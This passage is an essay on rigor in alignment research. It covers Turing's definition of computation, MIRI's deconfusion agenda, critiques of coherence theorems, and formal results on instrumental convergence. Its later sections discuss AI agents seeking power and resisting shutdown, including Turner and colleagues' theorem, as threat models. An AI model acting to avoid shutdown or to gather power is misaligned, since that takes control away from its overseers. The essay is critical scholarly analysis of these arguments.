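In alignment research, people can nearly always dismiss a counterexample by saying it "wasn't the sort of thing I meant." If someone claims that agents will behave in a certain way and a critic points to a system that doesn't, the claimant can reply that the system isn't really an agent. The critic can't disprove this, because researchers haven't agreed on what an agent is.

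Tao's students rarely have to work without definitions. As he notes in *On requests for career advice*, undergraduates mostly learn polished theories worked out decades or even centuries ago. Newton and Leibniz were calculating with derivatives in the seventeenth century, but the epsilon-delta definition dates from the nineteenth. A student entering the rigorous stage today can read that definition in a textbook, and a lecturer can tell him whether he has understood it.

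"The rigorous stage" is ambiguous when people apply it to alignment, because it can describe a researcher's training or the state of the field. A researcher can learn probability theory or computability, which are as exact as calculus, but nobody has built an exact theory of goals that the field accepts, so she can't take a course in one. For the field, reaching a rigorous stage would mean defining its central terms as well as proving things about them.

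### Valid proofs about the wrong thing

Suppose someone defines an obedient machine as one that never acts against an instruction it has received. By this definition, a machine that destroys its own microphone on starting up is provably obedient, because it receives no instructions to act against.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition doesn't capture what people want when they ask for an obedient machine. A referee could confirm that the proof is valid without knowing what a machine is, but to judge whether the definition is adequate, she would have to think about actual machines and what people want from them.

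The obvious fix is to add that the machine must not interfere with its own hearing. Someone then has to define interference, and it isn't clear whether choosing to work in a noisy room counts. Each fix can be exact and still miss something.

### Why logicians accepted Turing's definition

Computation is probably the best-documented case of an informal idea that became exact. In 1928 David Hilbert asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide whether any given formula of first-order logic (a standard formal language for mathematics) is provable. Logicians could have recognized such a procedure without a definition of "mechanical procedure". But proving that none exists requires a claim about all possible procedures, and that claim needs a definition.

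The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper in finitely many steps, using no insight or ingenuity. This notion was informal because nobody had defined exactly what "no insight or ingenuity" meant.

Alonzo Church proposed to equate the functions people can calculate this way with those definable in the lambda calculus, a system of repeated substitution he had developed. Kurt Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory".

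Alan Turing, working independently, started from what people do when they calculate. In 1936 the word "computer" meant a clerk who did sums by hand. To add 478 and 356, the clerk looks at the 8 and the 6, writes 4, remembers to carry 1, and moves one column to the left. She can tell only finitely many symbols apart and can see only a few at once. She also has only finitely many states of mind, in this case "carry" and "don't carry". Turing argued that she could do the same work on a paper tape divided into squares, changing one square at a time. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with just these abilities, so it can compute whatever the clerk can.

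Gödel saw no good reason to believe Church's definition of computability was correct until he saw Turing's, which visibly resembled what a clerk does when calculating. Turing proved that the two definitions pick out exactly the same functions, so Church's had been correct all along. Church himself conceded that Turing's version made the match with the ordinary notion immediately evident.

The claim that Turing machines can compute every function a person could calculate by rote became known as the Church–Turing thesis. More evidence for it has accumulated since. Every such function anyone has examined has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine, and other logicians' definitions, some of which look nothing like Turing's, all give the same class of functions. This agreement is impressive, although in principle the logicians could all have missed the same thing. Emil Post complained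 that Church had disguised a working hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

Turing's answer to Hilbert rests on a theorem and a thesis. He proved that no Turing machine can decide which formulas are provable. To conclude that no mechanical procedure can decide this, we also need the thesis that any mechanical procedure can be carried out by a Turing machine. Someone who rejects the thesis can still accept the proof.

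Some logicians have tried to prove the thesis as well. In 2013 Saul Kripke argued that a computation is a kind of deduction, so that the thesis follows from a theorem of Gödel's, provided that every step of a computation can be stated in first-order logic. This assumption seems very plausible, but it needs the same sort of support as the thesis. A proof can usefully move the question of adequacy to a more obvious assumption, but it will still depend on some assumption about the informal notion.

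### Muehlhauser: from philosophy to software

Alignment theorists have worried about this step for more than a decade, but they usually don't use Tao's terms, so the comparison with his stages is an inference from their writing. Luke Muehlhauser's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) describes a sequence in which philosophers clarify a vague idea, mathematicians make it exact, and engineers turn it into software. At the time, Muehlhauser directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on agent foundations.

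His model case is causation. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought it was possible only by experiment. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that one can sometimes infer causes from observations alone. For example, suppose rain and a sprinkler on a timer both make a lawn wet. Over all days, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated. But if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained, so among the wet days they are related. By contrast, if A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are related overall but unrelated once you hold B fixed. Software can search data for such patterns, but the results depend on whether its assumptions fit the data, including the assumption that no unmeasured factor is producing the patterns.

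Muehlhauser places the sub-problems of alignment, which he calls Friendly AI, at different points along this sequence. Pearl's work had already led to usable software. Researchers had mathematically stated toy versions of the problem of how an AI could safely rewrite itself, but only to gain insight, and he doesn't claim they had solved the philosophical problem.

His example of a step that went partly wrong is Solomonoff induction, a general method for predicting a sequence of bits. The method considers every program that could have produced the bits observed so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length:

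$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $x$ is the observed sequence, the sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. A ten-bit program has weight 1/1024, while a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The method predicts the next bit by comparing $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$.

Muehlhauser reports that some very sophisticated thinkers called Solomonoff induction a perfect theory of induction. He thinks they were mistaken, for subtle reasons that he doesn't explain. One well-known gap is that the method considers only hypotheses that are programs, but no program can compute its prior, $M$. A reasoner using the method therefore can't consider the hypothesis that the world contains a reasoner like itself. A real AI would be part of the world it was reasoning about, so the definition leaves out something that matters for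 alignment, even though the mathematics is correct.

He writes that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but "much less skilled at turning philosophy into math, without leaving anything out". His sequence ends in working software, whereas Tao's ends in trained intuition. People can therefore check the result in a way Tao's stages don't allow, by running a causal inference program on cases where they already know the causes. But he modeled his sequence on causation, which was a success, and we can't infer from one success how often philosophers' ideas become working software.

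### Deconfusion

Five years later, MIRI described its aim as "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, defines this roughly as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example of confusion, he recalls wondering at age ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0.

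Georg Cantor's work resolves the puzzle. Two collections have the same size if you can pair off their members. If you put eight new items in front of the list 1, 2, 3, …, you can still pair the longer list with the old one by matching the first item with 1, the second with 2, and so on, so adding 8 doesn't change the size. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, because it depends on which members you remove. If you take away all the numbers above 8, eight are left, but if you take away the even numbers, infinitely many are left. By the age of twenty, Soares could think coherently about infinity even though he wasn't as good a mathematician as Cantor, because people can pass deconfusion on to one another.

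Soares thinks alignment researchers are still confused about things that sound much simpler. A Go program reasons about a board but not about the world, which is one reason not to worry that it will take over. A hunter-gatherer who believes spirits fill the forest reasons about the world, even though his theory of it is badly wrong. Soares can't say exactly what the difference is, and he expects that even his questions about it are confused.

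This also explains why MIRI valued logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares doesn't expect machine learning engineers to use it. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory.

Soares's favorite precedent supports his case less than he suggests. Michael Faraday explored electromagnetism through intuitions that he could express only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. But those notes recorded years of testing the intuitions on magnets and coils, so Maxwell had good reason to think he was formalizing something real.

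MIRI did plan to write software to test its intuitions, but it also decided to keep most of its research private by default, partly because an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares lists the loss of outside feedback among the drawbacks. He also admits that outsiders would have to judge most of MIRI's progress from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Progress is harder to judge here than it was for infinity. Anyone can see that 8 = 0 is nonsense, but a muddled idea of "optimization" may never lead to anything so obviously wrong, so researchers could mistakenly feel that they had become much less confused about it.

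### Is agent foundations more like mathematics or science?

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says the field is not quite mathematics or science. He wants to understand agents as they exist in the real world, but his methods are almost exclusively mathematical. He spends his time reading math books, thinking hard and trying to prove theorems. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

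He has several reasons for this. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks building one to study it would be fatally dangerous. He thinks existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he cares about. He also thinks AI reverses the usual scientific problem. Scientists normally observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas AI researchers know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to predict what will happen. So he believes the information he needs is already available, much as the axioms already settle whether a conjecture is true.

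Altair's main precedent is computability. He doubts that Archimedes could have worked it out, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have pointed him to the right concepts. But Altair thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have done so without inventing the transistor, and he notes that people developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. On this view, agent foundations researchers have already seen enough agents to develop a theory of them.

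In the longest reply under the essay, a commenter who describes himself as an outsider to AI safety objects that people find out by experiment whether their mathematics describes anything. He writes that mathematics has a "siren-like seduction" for people who are good at it because it seems to bring certainty, but that this certainty is unearned until they know the model fits. He adds that they remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and never hear about the rest.

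The commenter thinks the analogy with computation has the same selection bias. Computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a simple exact definition, and most ideas that people try to formalize may not have one. Even when a definition exists, people still have to learn when it is useful. Computer scientists often call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input size, but an algorithm that needs $10^{30}$ steps per item of input meets this definition and is useless in practice.

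He also argues that Altair has plenty to examine. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and current AI models are cheap to run. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, he sees no reason to trust what it implies about more powerful systems. He especially wants to know in what ways people and AI models are well described as agents, and he doesn't see how anyone could learn that from theorems alone.

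Another commenter replies that thinking from first principles has a much better record than this suggests, and cites Einstein's thought experiments and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an irregular crystal. The commenter adds that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that base rates leave out how valuable the successes were. The critic answers that scientists kept those ideas because later observations supported them. Both seem to be right, since the defender is describing how people find good concepts and the critic is describing how they learn which ones are good.

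Altair's reply narrows the disagreement considerably. He used "experiments" to mean things like training neural networks, and he says he is "constantly fretting" about whether his assumptions match reality. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years he doesn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years. A critic who had compared the field to string theory asked to see such predictions. Another commenter offered one, that language models would do reasonably well at Solomonoff-style prediction without extra training. He says they apparently do, but calls the evidence very loose.

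Other commenters dispute Altair's claim that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. They reply that he was trying to solve Hilbert's problem, which was pure mathematics. Altair says he isn't very confident of his version. The correction matters somewhat because Hilbert's problem gave Turing a precise question to answer with his definition, and nobody has posed an equally precise one about agents.

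A larger difference is that Turing was describing something everybody could already observe, a person doing sums on paper, so he didn't need experiments. If Altair wants a theory of agents in general, ordinary experience of people and animals might serve him almost as well. But if the theory has to cover powerful agents unlike any that exist, he is in a much worse position than Turing was, and his claim that he already has enough information looks doubtful. One sympathetic commenter adds that agents may be more like ecosystems or economies, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behavior.

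### Pre-rigorous is not the same as pre-paradigmatic

Alignment writers more often call their field "pre-paradigmatic" than "pre-rigorous". The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). One thing Kuhn meant by "paradigm" was an achievement that a scientific community accepts as a model of which problems to work on and what a solution looks like. He argued that before Newton, optics had competing schools, and each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

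A field is pre-paradigmatic if its members don't share problems and standards, while reasoning is pre-rigorous if the person doing it can't yet state and prove the claim exactly. Eighteenth-century calculus had something like a paradigm without rigorous foundations. Mathematicians largely agreed on what it was for and how to use it, and they calculated the motions of planets with it, although nobody had given a satisfactory definition of a limit.

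Agent foundations is in some ways the opposite case. Its researchers have proved theorems, including some about logical induction, but Altair says they are still working out which mathematical objects to study. More rigor may not help much with that, because they could prove many more theorems about each candidate and still disagree just as much about which one describes an agent.

### Anyone can prove a claim if they choose the definitions

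Much of what Tao says about individuals still applies in alignment. A researcher who can't state her claim exactly, even when given the definitions, is much like his first-year student. Stating a claim exactly can also expose bad intuitions before any theory is settled. For example, people could see the flaw in the definition of obedience without building a machine that breaks its own microphone.

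Tao's test for the post-rigorous stage is whether someone can make a loose argument rigorous on demand. Passing it proves less in alignment than in mathematics. In calculus the test is hard to pass because the student can't choose what "derivative" means. An alignment researcher usually chooses her own definitions, and with enough freedom she can find some from which almost any conclusion follows. A valid proof then shows that she can do mathematics, but it may not show that she is right about AI.

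She therefore also needs to test whether her definitions fit systems that people can examine. She could apply a definition of "pursuing a goal" to a thermostat, a chess program, a language model and a person. If it classes all four together, it probably doesn't capture what she cares about. She could also use it to make predictions. If a system is pursuing a goal, blocking its usual route should often lead it to try another, and she can write down in advance which systems she expects to do this.

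In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?*, the interviewer asks Tao about John von Neumann's warning that a subject may degenerate if it moves too far from its empirical source. Tao agrees that even pure mathematics has to be grounded.

Altair is right that tests on today's systems can't settle everything. A definition of "goal" might fit every system that researchers can examine now and still fail for one that can tell when they are testing it.

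## What happened when the coherence arguments were stated exactly?

Nobody can test a definition on AI systems that don't exist yet, so alignment researchers would like a theorem that covers every capable agent, whatever its goals. From about 2007, many of them believed they had one. They said mathematicians had already proved that anyone could exploit an agent that didn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

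Each possible outcome of a gamble is assigned a number, called its utility. The gamble's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

### Taxi rides and theorems

The intuition behind coherence arguments comes from circular preferences. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page from an online encyclopedia that covered alignment, repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Each taxi ride takes her somewhere she likes better, but after three rides she is back where she started with less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. More generally, a strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect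 the agent cares about and worse in none.

Arbital generalizes from this example, suggesting that "we might be able to prove some kind of theorem" about every agent without a consistent preference ordering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was more confident in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He wrote that if we can't see your behavior as fitting expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". He also said that his own demonstrations weren't the professional-grade theorems, and gave Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as examples of those.

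Other writers used this in a larger argument that advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies, so they will maximize expected utility, so they will probably seek power and resist being shut down. Critics had mostly attacked the later steps. Some, including the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, objected that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches forever maximizes the function that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered him by defending the weaker claim that the arguments give a reason to expect some pressure toward goal-directedness. Shah and Grace disagreed about what follows from the theorems, but both assumed that the theorems existed.

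### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best known of these theorems is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. Write $X \succeq Y$ if the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ if it strictly prefers $X$. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$, or both.
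- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then a chance $p$ of $X$ and otherwise $Z$ is strictly better than the same chance of $Y$ and otherwise $Z$, for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is strictly better than $Y$, and some other mixture of them is strictly worse.

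An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \geq \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $X$ and $Y$ give to the outcome $x_i$.

To see where the utility numbers come from, suppose someone prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris, and Paris to staying home. Give Rome utility 1 and home utility 0. Now offer her a choice between Paris for certain and a gamble that gives her Rome with probability $p$ and home otherwise. If $p$ is near 1 she takes the gamble, and if it is near 0 she takes Paris. The axioms guarantee exactly one value in between at which she is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, Paris has utility 0.7. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out that one number per outcome is then enough to fix her preferences among uncountably many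 lotteries.

Without completeness, she might have no preference between Paris and the gamble for every $p$ from 0.6 to 0.8, in which case no single number is the right one for Paris.

The theorem is about a set of preferences at one moment. It involves no trades, and it doesn't imply that someone who violates an axiom will lose anything.

### Thornley looks up the theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT on LessWrong) checked the results that alignment writers had been citing. He looked for a theorem stating that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and found none.

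Savage's theorem resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. It doesn't involve exploitation either. Cox's theorem, which Yudkowsky had mentioned, concerns degrees of belief, not preferences.

Two of the cited results do involve losses. Dutch book arguments are about people whose probabilities violate the rules of probability. If someone thinks rain has a 60% chance and no rain also has a 60% chance, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She has then spent $1.20 and will get back exactly $1. But the argument constrains only her beliefs. She could correct them and still have preferences that no utility function fits.

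The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence arguments. Roughly, a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that agents need complete preferences to avoid being dominated.

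### The egg and the album

Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks. An agent that faces two options has to do something, but it can lack a preference between them in two ways. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. If you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may still leave you with no preference. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

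The dollar test assumes that improving one of two tied options breaks the tie if the person can compare them. Suppose someone can taste a difference of two grams of sugar in her coffee but not of one. She prefers 12 grams to 10, but is indifferent between 11 and either of them. Sweetening the 10-gram cup to 12 doesn't break its tie with the 11-gram cup, although she can compare all three. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness. It also argues that such tests need not show any problem for rational choice.

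The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A−), and has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. Someone can exploit this gap by offering the agent two trades. If it starts with A, it may accept a swap for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then accept a swap of B for A−, which leaves it a dollar worse off. This can happen even if the agent knew from the start which trades were coming.

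Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to the album.

The rule can't force the agent to act against its preferences elsewhere, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the trades in advance, and it can reason backward from the later ones. Suppose it turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent has to take Z, although it prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options are then worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

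### What the rule costs

An agent that follows this rule has to remember what it has refused, and the proof fails unless it can also foresee its trades. Thornley replies that a loss due to ignorance isn't the fault of the agent's preferences, but this helps less in predicting what real AI systems will do. He later said he had become less convinced that assuming foresight was reasonable in that setting. One commenter adds that the rule works only if others accept a refusal, which a stronger agent may not do.

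The rule also makes choices depend on history. Two agents with the same preferences might both hold the album and be offered the egg, and only one would refuse it. The more options an agent turns down, the more it has to behave as if its preferences were complete. After choosing A over B, for example, it must treat A as better than a slightly worse version of B, though it can still have no preference between A and a slightly better version of B. Thornley accepts that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent would behave exactly as if its preferences were complete, but thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

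The first wording of the rule was also too strong. Suppose someone has a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and she turns down $40 for it. The coin lands tails, and she is then offered $39 for the ticket. The rule would have forbidden her to take the money because she had refused $40. After a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley limited the rule to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

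The agent can also miss gains. Suppose it starts with the plain egg and knows that it can swap the egg for the album and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. It might keep the egg, since it doesn't prefer the album, and so pass up a free dollar. Thornley makes this objection to an older rule of John Wentworth's, under which an agent trades only for things it strictly prefers. But Thornley's own rule, as he worded it, doesn't seem to prevent the loss either, because the agent hasn't yet turned anything down when it decides to keep the egg.

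### The defenders reply

Many of the comments under the post were about the title. One commenter compared it to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because voting systems can escape their assumptions. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result that derives a property of agents from reasonable-looking principles, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem obviously counts. Thornley was happy to give up the term. He argued that under any definition, either the theorem doesn't exist or it doesn't support the conclusion about advanced AI.

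Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem on the spot. For transitivity, he gave the usual circular money pump. For completeness, he said that if the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him finish a pump, and added, "I don't expect you'll be objecting, right?" He combined these arguments with the complete class theorem and declared Thornley's title refuted. But an agent that follows the rule does object to such swaps. Yudkowsky then compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Thornley answered that a rock counts as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. As an example, he offered an agent with preferences like those over the egg and the album.

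Another reply is that decision theory is about behavior, so gaps in an agent's preferences don't matter if it acts consistently. Thornley answers that behavior alone doesn't show whether an agent is being exploited. If an agent pays to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla, it is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. To predict what an agent will do, we have to specify what its preferences are about, and then an observer can detect gaps from its behavior.

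The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave the most careful defence of completeness in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He claims that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. In the egg example, the agent is free to refuse the second trade. Gustafsson argues that accepting it can't be irrational, because the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still get, and A is no longer available. But accepting both trades is irrational, so the mistake must have been accepting the first. From this he derives a general duty to avoid such situations, and then constructs a pump in which an agent with incomplete preferences can't avoid being exploited.

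This is a serious argument, because ignoring what you can no longer have is often good advice. But it is about what rationality requires, while the alignment argument depends on a prediction about what advanced systems will do. An AI that keeps track of the options it has turned down doesn't satisfy Gustafsson's premise, even if he is right to call it irrational. His money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they can't be used against an agent with incomplete preferences.

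### Two friends and a pizza

In June 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as two friends, each of whom can veto a trade. David's utilities are 3 for anchovy pizza, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. John's are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

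John and David can both gain by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto some of the time, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Suppose they would have ended up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30%, and the contract lowers mushroom to 30% and raises pepperoni to 40%. David's expected utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and John's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such a system has a reason to complete its preferences, and will keep doing so until it maximizes a single utility function.

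They say that the argument isn't fully rigorous and that they hope someone else will make it so. The friends think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they take trades. They also have to agree on which offers are likely.

Two months later Sami Petersen replied with proofs, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent invulnerable only if it is safe from losses and never passes up a sure gain, such as the missed dollar. His agent compares whole plans, discards the unacceptable ones, and picks any remaining plan that wasn't strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that this agent is invulnerable when it knows what will happen, and that it is also invulnerable under uncertainty if it reasons backward from later choices. He also proves that backward reasoning with a slightly weaker rule isn't enough, which would have been hard to guess.

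The friends in the pizza case lost out because they judged each trade separately. If an agent that plans ahead holds mushroom and knows it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it can see that accepting both trades leads to something better than mushroom. So it never stays with mushroom, although it may stop at anchovy. It does this without signing a contract or acquiring a preference between anchovy and mushroom.

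One could object that choosing a plan amounts to completing one's preferences early. Petersen replies by comparing the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but it was free to go either way. This reply is weaker when an agent faces choices it hadn't conceived of, so he proves limits on completion for some of those cases. If no new options appear, no completion occurs, and if they do, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much can occur.

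These results show that capable agents with gaps are possible in theory, but not that training would produce one or that a real system could feasibly compare whole plans.

### Incompleteness has a price of its own

Other work has found problems that don't involve money pumps. Suppose a coin flip decided which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and you don't know the result. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box is equally likely to hold the egg or the album, so the left one seems better. But if you knew which box held the egg, you would have no preference between them, whichever box it was. This makes it unclear why you should prefer the left box now.

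Tomi Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you should take the dollar. The opposing principle is that you needn't prefer one gamble to another if the other is guaranteed not to give you an outcome you like less. With complete preferences, this principle doesn't conflict with theirs.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, found a similar clash. It seems obvious that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to at least one of the other's. Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, this principle is incompatible with independence. So someone who gives up completeness to escape the coherence argument may have to give up another plausible axiom.

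### What was left of the intuition

In the taxi example, an agent that pays for each step around a circle does lose money, at least if it judges each trade separately. But this shows only that strict preferences shouldn't run in circles, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. It can avoid being money-pumped by looking ahead, though it will sometimes pay a penny for A to avoid a branch where it would be offered C and could then pay more pennies to trade up. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but it isn't a dominated choice.

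A weaker theorem may hold for agents whose preferences are transitive but incomplete. A commenter conjectured that such an agent behaves as if it had picked one utility function at random from a set before the game and then played by it. Thornley thought this sounded right and said it roughly matched a published theorem. If the conjecture holds, Yudkowsky was close to right about how competent behavior looks within a single game. The claim that a theorem forces every capable agent to have one utility function for everything still fails.

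This matters in practice because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. An agent with no preference between stopping early and late might not use resources to change which happens. Wentworth and Lorell wrote up their argument because it would rule out this proposal.

The mistake lasted about sixteen years, from Omohundro's 2007 paper to 2023. Omohundro said he had derived expected utility "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked the completeness axiom, and for gambles he relied on a paper that assumed every axiom except independence. In Tao's terms, this is the rigorous-stage mistake of citing a theorem without verifying a crucial hypothesis. People who repeated the claim could have found the mistake by reading the theorems' statements.

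Some people knew about the gap. Economists had been studying utility without completeness since a 1962 paper by Robert Aumann, and *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls the axiom "normatively dubious". On the forums, Wentworth pointed out in *Why Subagents?* (2019), four years before Thornley's post, that an agent with incomplete preferences might be impossible to exploit even though no utility function describes it. The general claim still continued to circulate. In 2023 Wentworth retracted his point because Soares had persuaded him with the contract argument. Neither of them had written that argument out until Thornley's shutdown proposal made it seem important.

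Since then, some defenders have stated smaller claims more exactly. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) proves a result for a setting where each state and action determine the next state and the agent's values concern only the state at a final time. This setting leaves out gambles, which were the subject of the original theorem. *Representation Theorems in Alignment*, a short introduction from March 2026, counts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a coherence theorem only on a loose definition and explains it without mentioning exploitation.

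## What happened when the arguments about power-seeking and scheming were stated exactly?

The coherence arguments were meant to show that a capable AI would maximize some utility function. According to a companion argument, the details of that function hardly matter, because an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it has money and computers and nobody can switch it off.

### Bostrom's thesis contains several claims

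Omohundro, whose taxi example started the coherence arguments, also argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would acquire resources and protect themselves. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, had imagined an extreme case in which a machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole planet into computing hardware. It does the same to people, without any hostility, because it can use their atoms.

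Bostrom wrote that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that a means is useful from the claim that agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Agents can also pursue some power without pursuing a great deal of it, as most people do when they want a salary but don't try to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

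*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "help", or promote, a goal. It examines two accounts from the philosophical literature and does not find that either supports the frightening conclusion.

Other researchers suspected that the idea came from projecting human ambition onto machines. A theorem could help test this suspicion, because it would have to derive the ambition from the structure of the problem.

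### Three open doors and an off switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved such a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which a machine learning conference published in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

Suppose an agent has two actions. One switches it off permanently. The other leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the agent can stay forever in whichever room it picks. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A perfectly patient agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so it goes to whichever of the four end states (shutdown or one of the rooms) has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the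 agent goes to the hallway in 3/4 of the draws and accepts shutdown in 1/4.

How often the agent accepts shutdown depends on its patience. A completely impatient agent compares only the two possible next states, the hallway and the off state, so it accepts shutdown half the time.

The theorem also applies when the rewards aren't random. Suppose that being off is worth 9 and the rooms are worth 2, 5 and 7. This agent prefers to be off, but if you swap the 9 with the reward of any room, it prefers that room. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states, 6 put the 9 on the off state and 18 put it on a room. In general, one fixed swap turns every reward function that favors shutdown into a different one that favors staying on, so at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor staying on as favor shutdown, which is what the paper means by "most".

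In their Pac-Man example, Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but ignore the usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single terminal state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

The paper also defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

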